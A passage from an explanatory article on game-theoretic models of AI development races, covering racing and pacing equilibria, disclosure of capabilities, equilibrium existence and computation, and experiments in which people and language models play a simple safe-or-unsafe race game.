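- **High trust, above 17%:** stopping at once remains an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever in any equilibrium if trust is well above the threshold. The probability is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If a rival is as likely to be rational as not, this is about 4%.

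The thresholds are this low because disaster is so likely in this example that racing is worth little. The zones are the more general result, but they still depend on a simplified version of the model in which the trade-off never changes.

Faster news can make matters worse. Suppose each firm has an 8.3% chance of being rational. With an average delay of 3, trust is in the medium zone, so firms may stop together. With a delay of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because the wait for proof is short enough to tempt firms away from stopping together. With a delay of 0.5, a rational rival hears the news soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so two rational firms are no longer certain to race forever.

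### Racing, pacing and a hidden lead

In Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from a pause to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant rate, which is slower than full speed. Disaster can occur only when the leading firm is above the safe level. Two firms *race* if they always go at full speed and *pace* if they advance together with the safe level.

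Suppose, as an invented example, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. The safe level rises at half of full speed, firms discount profits at 30% a year, and the disaster rate is constant above the safe level. If both firms pace, each gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth. A leader that slows to the same speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points. The equilibria follow this pattern:

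- At a disaster rate below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 5% to 10%, both are equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The general cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the effect of a firm's own development on its profit, β is the effect of its rival's development, and g is the speed of safety research. They apply to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safe level. When the disaster rate rises with distance above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace that varying rate with the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

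If the disaster rate is 9% and the two firms start level at the safe threshold, pacing is worth 4.00 times current annual profit to each firm and racing is worth 3.45. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm cannot get the benefits of pacing on its own. If it slows while the two are level, its rival takes the lead and the risk does not change. If it slows while it is ahead, it is safe only until its rival catches up.

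Fudenberg and Koh prove existence by constructing pure strategies and checking them against all deviations. They need an extra convention because in continuous time a pair of strategies may not determine what happens. Suppose each firm keeps pace with the safe level when exactly on it and otherwise races. Two firms that reach the level from below could stay on it or go straight past, because their speed at a single instant has no effect on their capability. Fudenberg and Koh allow every path consistent with the strategies, and each firm values the strategies by whichever of these paths is best for it. An equilibrium outcome must be a path that is best for both firms.

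That version has no private information. In an extension, each firm sees its rival's progress only after the fixed lag described in the first section, and profits and risk depend only on systems already deployed. A firm that stops pacing can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. The table applies the paper's formula to the example.

| Disaster rate above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
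|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Racing is an equilibrium at every lag. These results are for Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require a firm's response to a departure from pacing to be sensible. Below 10%, however, the threat to race in response is credible whatever the firm believes about its rival's hidden progress. At 9%, giving up one unit of capability would lower log profit by 0.20 but reduce the cumulative disaster rate by at most 0.18. Racing is therefore the best response to any departure, and the modeller doesn't need to specify those beliefs.

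In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm privately knows whether and when it has stopped and whether it is rational. In their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, everyone knows the starting capabilities, and only recent development is hidden. Neither paper describes a race in which developers start with privately drawn capabilities, so a model of such a race needs a separate existence proof.

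### Proving strength to a rival

A developer with private capability may choose to prove it, for instance by letting outsiders test an unreleased model. Whether this deters or provokes a rival depends on how close the two are. In another constructed example, two developers compete in a Tullock contest, where each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Both know that winning is worth 1 to B. Winning is equally likely to be worth 0.25, 1 or 4 to A, and only A knows which value is correct. If A never proves which it is, B spends 0.18.

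| Value of winning to A | B's spending if A proves its value | A's payoff from proof | A's payoff if all types stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.560 | 2.483 |

B spends most when A's value equals its own. Proof that A's value is 1 rather than 0.25 therefore makes B spend more, while proof that it is 4 rather than 1 makes B spend less. As a result, the weakest and strongest types of A want to prove their value, and the middle type wants to hide it. In equilibrium, the weakest and strongest types provide proof, so B infers that a silent A is the middle type and spends 0.25, just as it would if the middle type had provided proof.

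If proof counts as the higher action, this strategy is not monotone, because it goes from proof to silence and back to proof as A gets stronger. The strategies are still pure, and they become monotone if the modeller ranks A's types by how far they are from B in either direction, as in the earlier examples of relabelling. The result also depends on A being able to prove its claims. Every type of A wants B to spend less, so without proof they would all make whichever claim achieved that, and B would learn nothing.

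Whether a firm wants to reveal its progress also depends on the kind of race. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which firms take turns making costly steps towards a finish line. As soon as one firm is ahead, its competitors quit, so a firm would want to show a lead. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's own model, a firm that revealed it was close to stopping would prompt its rival to stop first, so firms would want to hide their progress.

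A developer can also commit to disclosure before it knows what it will have to disclose, so that its rivals cannot infer anything from the decision. In the spending contest, this commitment has almost no effect on A's payoff, which averages 0.94 with or without it. Commitment is more valuable when two firms are trying to pace each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress through an outside evaluator, such as METR, stationed inside the company. In the pacing example with a disaster rate of 7.5%, cutting the lag from three years to one would make pacing an equilibrium, although racing would remain one too.

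## What to do when no monotone equilibrium can be shown

Some races have no monotone equilibrium, and others may have one that no known theorem covers. In either case, a modeller can look for a mixed equilibrium, a pure equilibrium that is not monotone, an approximate equilibrium, or an equilibrium of a version of the game with finitely many actions. Each supports different claims about what developers will do.

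### What the modeller can still claim

A **mixed equilibrium** is the easiest to obtain, since every game with finitely many types and actions has one. It supports claims about probabilities and averages, such as the risk of disaster or how often a weak developer beats a strong one, but not about what a developer with a given capability will do. To get numbers, the modeller must compute an equilibrium as well as prove that one exists. If there are several, the numbers hold only for the one computed.

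In a **pure equilibrium that is not monotone**, every type has a definite action, but more capable developers may bid less than less capable ones. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also works as a safety race with enmity 1. Two developers' capabilities are equally likely to be 0 and 1, 1/2 and 1/2, or 1 and 0, and scores are multiples of 0.1. A developer with capability 1 knows that its rival has capability 0, so it scores 0.1 and wins. In a monotone equilibrium, a developer with capability 1/2 could then score at most 0.1. But it knows that its rival also has capability 1/2, and either would gain by scoring 0.2, so no monotone equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies.

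The race has a pure equilibrium in which capabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 lead to scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.1. A modeller can therefore say that developers of middling capability take the most risk, with a safety level of 0.1 compared with 0.9 for the strongest. If a pure equilibrium comes from purification, however, the action may depend on an irrelevant private number, so a pattern like this may mean nothing.

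In an **ε-approximate equilibrium**, no developer of any type can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by changing its action. If the prize is 1 and ε is 0.01, that limit is 1% of the prize. Developers therefore have little reason to change their plans, but this doesn't show that an exact equilibrium exists or that they would behave similarly in one. Some definitions limit only the average gain across a developer's types, so a rare type could still gain much more than ε.

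The last option is to find an exact equilibrium of **a version of the game with finitely many actions**. If developers buy chips in whole units, this version may be more realistic. Otherwise, the modeller should report the step size and check that the conclusions hold with smaller steps.

### A numerical check for any claimed equilibrium

A modeller can test a claimed equilibrium without knowing how anyone derived it:

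1. Fix the rivals' strategies.
2. For each type on a fine grid, compute the expected payoff from every action in the available range.
3. Subtract the payoff from the action that the claimed strategy prescribes, and record the largest gain over all types.
4. Refine the grid and see whether this gain goes to zero.

If developers differ, the modeller repeats the check for each one. The modeller does not need to test randomized deviations, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs from single actions.

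In the safety race with two teams, enmity 1 and capabilities uniform between 0 and 1, the claimed equilibrium score is half a team's capability. If the rival follows this rule, a team with capability 0.8 that chooses a score k of up to 0.5 has an expected payoff of (0.8 − k) · 2k. This payoff peaks at 0.32 when k = 0.4. Scores above 0.5 win for certain but yield less than 0.3, so the prescribed score of 0.4 is the team's best choice.

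Suppose someone claims that the equilibrium score is 0.6 times capability. If its rival follows this rule, a team with capability 0.8 expects a payoff of (0.8 − k) · k/0.6 from a score k of up to 0.6. The rule gives a score of 0.48, which yields 0.256, but a score of 0.4 yields 0.267. A team with capability x can gain up to x²/60 by deviating, so the largest gain, at x = 1, is 1/60, or about 0.017.

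The next calculation shows why the grid has to be refined. Each type rounds the score its rule prescribes to the nearest multiple of the step size. A coin toss decides ties, and a deviating team may choose any score.

| Step between scores | Largest gain if the rule is 0.5x | Largest gain if the rule is 0.6x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.017 |

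Rounding gives many types the same score, so a team can gain by scoring slightly more and winning the ties. With steps of 0.1, this makes the two rules look almost equally bad. As the steps shrink, the gain disappears for the true equilibrium and levels off at 1/60 for the false one.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove a general bound for rounding equilibrium bids in first-price auctions. Suppose n identical bidders have independent values with a density of at most D, and every number between 0 and 1 is within δ of an allowed bid. If the continuous equilibrium is rounded to the allowed bids, no bidder can gain more than 2nDδ by switching to another allowed bid, apart from numerical error. With uniform values and allowed bids 0.01 apart, the bound is 0.02 for two bidders and 0.05 for five.

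The modeller can also bound what the check misses between grid points. In a safety race with enmity 1, a score between two grid points wins no more often than the upper point, and its safety level is less than one step higher. Its payoff is therefore at most one step above that of the upper point.

Testing only nearby actions can miss a large profitable deviation. Under the false solution to the all-pay race in the first section, a developer with capability 0.5 would gain 0.125 by spending nothing. By imitating a type 0.01 away, it would gain only 0.00005, which could be mistaken for rounding error.

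The prediction can also be far off even when no team would gain much by deviating. Under the rule 0.6x, no team can gain more than 0.017 by deviating, but the implied disaster risk is 0.73 instead of 0.67. At decisiveness 10, the faulty formula for the noisy race also overstated the risk, yet a developer of middling capability lost almost nothing by following it. This happens because payoffs are flat near their peak, so a developer loses little by choosing a noticeably different safety level.

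Finally, the modeller should also apply the check to the limit of the strategies. Lebrun's all-pay example has an equilibrium when spending comes in steps, but none when it can take any value. If B uses its strategy from the stepped version but may deviate to any amount, it can gain at most one step. This gain vanishes as the steps shrink, so the game with unrestricted spending has an approximate equilibrium for every positive ε. At the limit of these strategies, however, B could gain almost half its value by spending a tiny amount.

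### Computing equilibria when capabilities are correlated

Checking a claimed equilibrium takes little computation, even with correlated types, but finding one can be much harder. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that a computer can quickly calculate expected payoffs in a first-price auction, and their results carry over to safety races with enmity 1.

Single crossing can fail when capabilities come in separate clusters, as they may if a new training method either works or fails. Athey's result for affiliated first-price auctions doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every combination of values within the range is possible. In an example by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, recast as a race, developers A and B can score 0, 1/4 or 1/2. Half the time, both have capabilities between 1/4 and 3/8. Otherwise, A's capability is between 3/8 and 1/2, and B's is between 7/8 and 1. B scores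 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

With a capability of 5/16, A strictly prefers a score of 1/4, which ties, to a score of 0, which loses. With a capability of 7/16, both scores lose to B's 1/2, which A could match only with negative safety, so A is indifferent between them. This violates single crossing, which requires the strict preference to persist at higher capabilities. The modeller cannot rely on giving every combination a small probability to fix this, because doing so can destroy affiliation.

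The other half of single crossing still holds: if a higher score is at least as good as a lower one, it remains so at higher capabilities. This still guarantees monotone best replies, but Athey's proof also needs the average of two best replies to be a best reply. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this for densities that are constant on each of finitely many blocks. The difficult case is a range of capabilities where a low and a high score are both best but a score between them might not be. Within a small enough part of that range, A's chance of winning with a given score does not depend on its capability. Extra capability then raises the payoff from a score in proportion to that chance, so two scores can remain equally good only if they give the same chance of winning. The lower score would then be better, unless that chance is zero. The best payoff must therefore be zero, which the middle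 score also gives.

It follows that a monotone pure equilibrium exists if there are finitely many bids and the bidders' private values are affiliated and have a density of this kind, even if the density has gaps. If some individual values have positive probability, a monotone equilibrium still exists, but it may have to be mixed, even with two identical bidders whose values are independent.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when bidders' values can be correlated in any way and there are finitely many values and bids, so no known method is fast in every case. They prove this by turning a logical formula into an auction in which some bidders' strategies stand for "true" or "false". If the formula cannot be satisfied, at least one pair of bidders cannot find bids that are best replies to each other.

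A mixed equilibrium always exists in these auctions, but it can be hard to find. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that computing even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding one. The result holds for some fixed level of accuracy, however large the auction, and even when the only possible bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5. The proof represents numbers as probabilities of a high bid and uses small groups of bidders to add or invert them, so finding an equilibrium amounts to solving a circuit.

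These results concern the hardest cases, with many bidders and specially designed correlations. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a method that is fast for any fixed ε when there is a fixed number of bidders with affiliated values, or any number of identical bidders. One step reduces the number of allowed bids to M, which adds at most 1/M to the gain from deviating. The method is therefore fast for a race among five leading developers if their capabilities are affiliated and enmity is 1, although the computing time rises steeply as ε shrinks. Chen and colleagues note that the complexity for independent values remains unknown.

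### How people and language models play

Even a correctly computed equilibrium may be a poor prediction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race online. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied. A winner could then lose everything, with probability equal to a maximum risk times the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

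The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated equilibria for two versions with finitely many strategies. In the first, a player could only play Safe every time or Unsafe every time. The second added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium play with two strategies | Equilibrium play with four strategies | Observed share of Unsafe choices |
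|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All Unsafe | All Unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | All Safe or all Unsafe | All Unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | All Safe or all Unsafe | All Safe | 56.4% |

The four-strategy version predicts a complete switch between 60% and 90%, but the players' behaviour hardly changed. The two-strategy version predicts no particular change there, so which strategies the model includes matters as much as the equilibrium concept.

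The numerical check also shows that the four-strategy equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the race people played, a problem the paper does not discuss. At 90%, two players who start Safe and copy each other expect 59 points each. A player facing such a rival could instead choose Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth onwards. That player would always finish half a step ahead and expect about 64.5 points after allowing for the risk. The four-strategy equilibrium's failure at 90% is therefore little evidence about equilibrium in general.

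Other results suggest that behaviour was only loosely tied to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model in which players copy successful strategies. It fitted best when copying was close to random, with players adopting a strategy that earned 50 points more than their own only 62% of the time. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If that move was Unsafe, the odds roughly doubled. That analysis was exploratory and does not establish that one player's move caused the other's.

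Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models. No single equilibrium strategy describes all seven. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The evolutionary version of the four-strategy game predicts Unsafe shares of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 did show a similar drop, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%.

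Some models may not be able to work out a best reply. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97.4% of questions about the rules of the race but only 16.7% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. With one description of the race, it chose Safe every time at all three risk levels. Pham and colleagues call the mismatch with the evolutionary prediction "a boundary rather than a failed equilibrium test", because the prediction concerns a population in which successful strategies spread, whereas the models were responding to prompts.

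Neither experiment tests whether more capable developers bid higher. Fernández Domingos and Han gave both players the same abilities and showed them the same information, including each other's progress and accumulated risk. Pham and colleagues say that their race does not model uncertainty about real capabilities. The human players differed privately in their tolerance for risk, but their tolerance, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. A direct test would give each player a private speed, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and compare the choices of fast and slow players.
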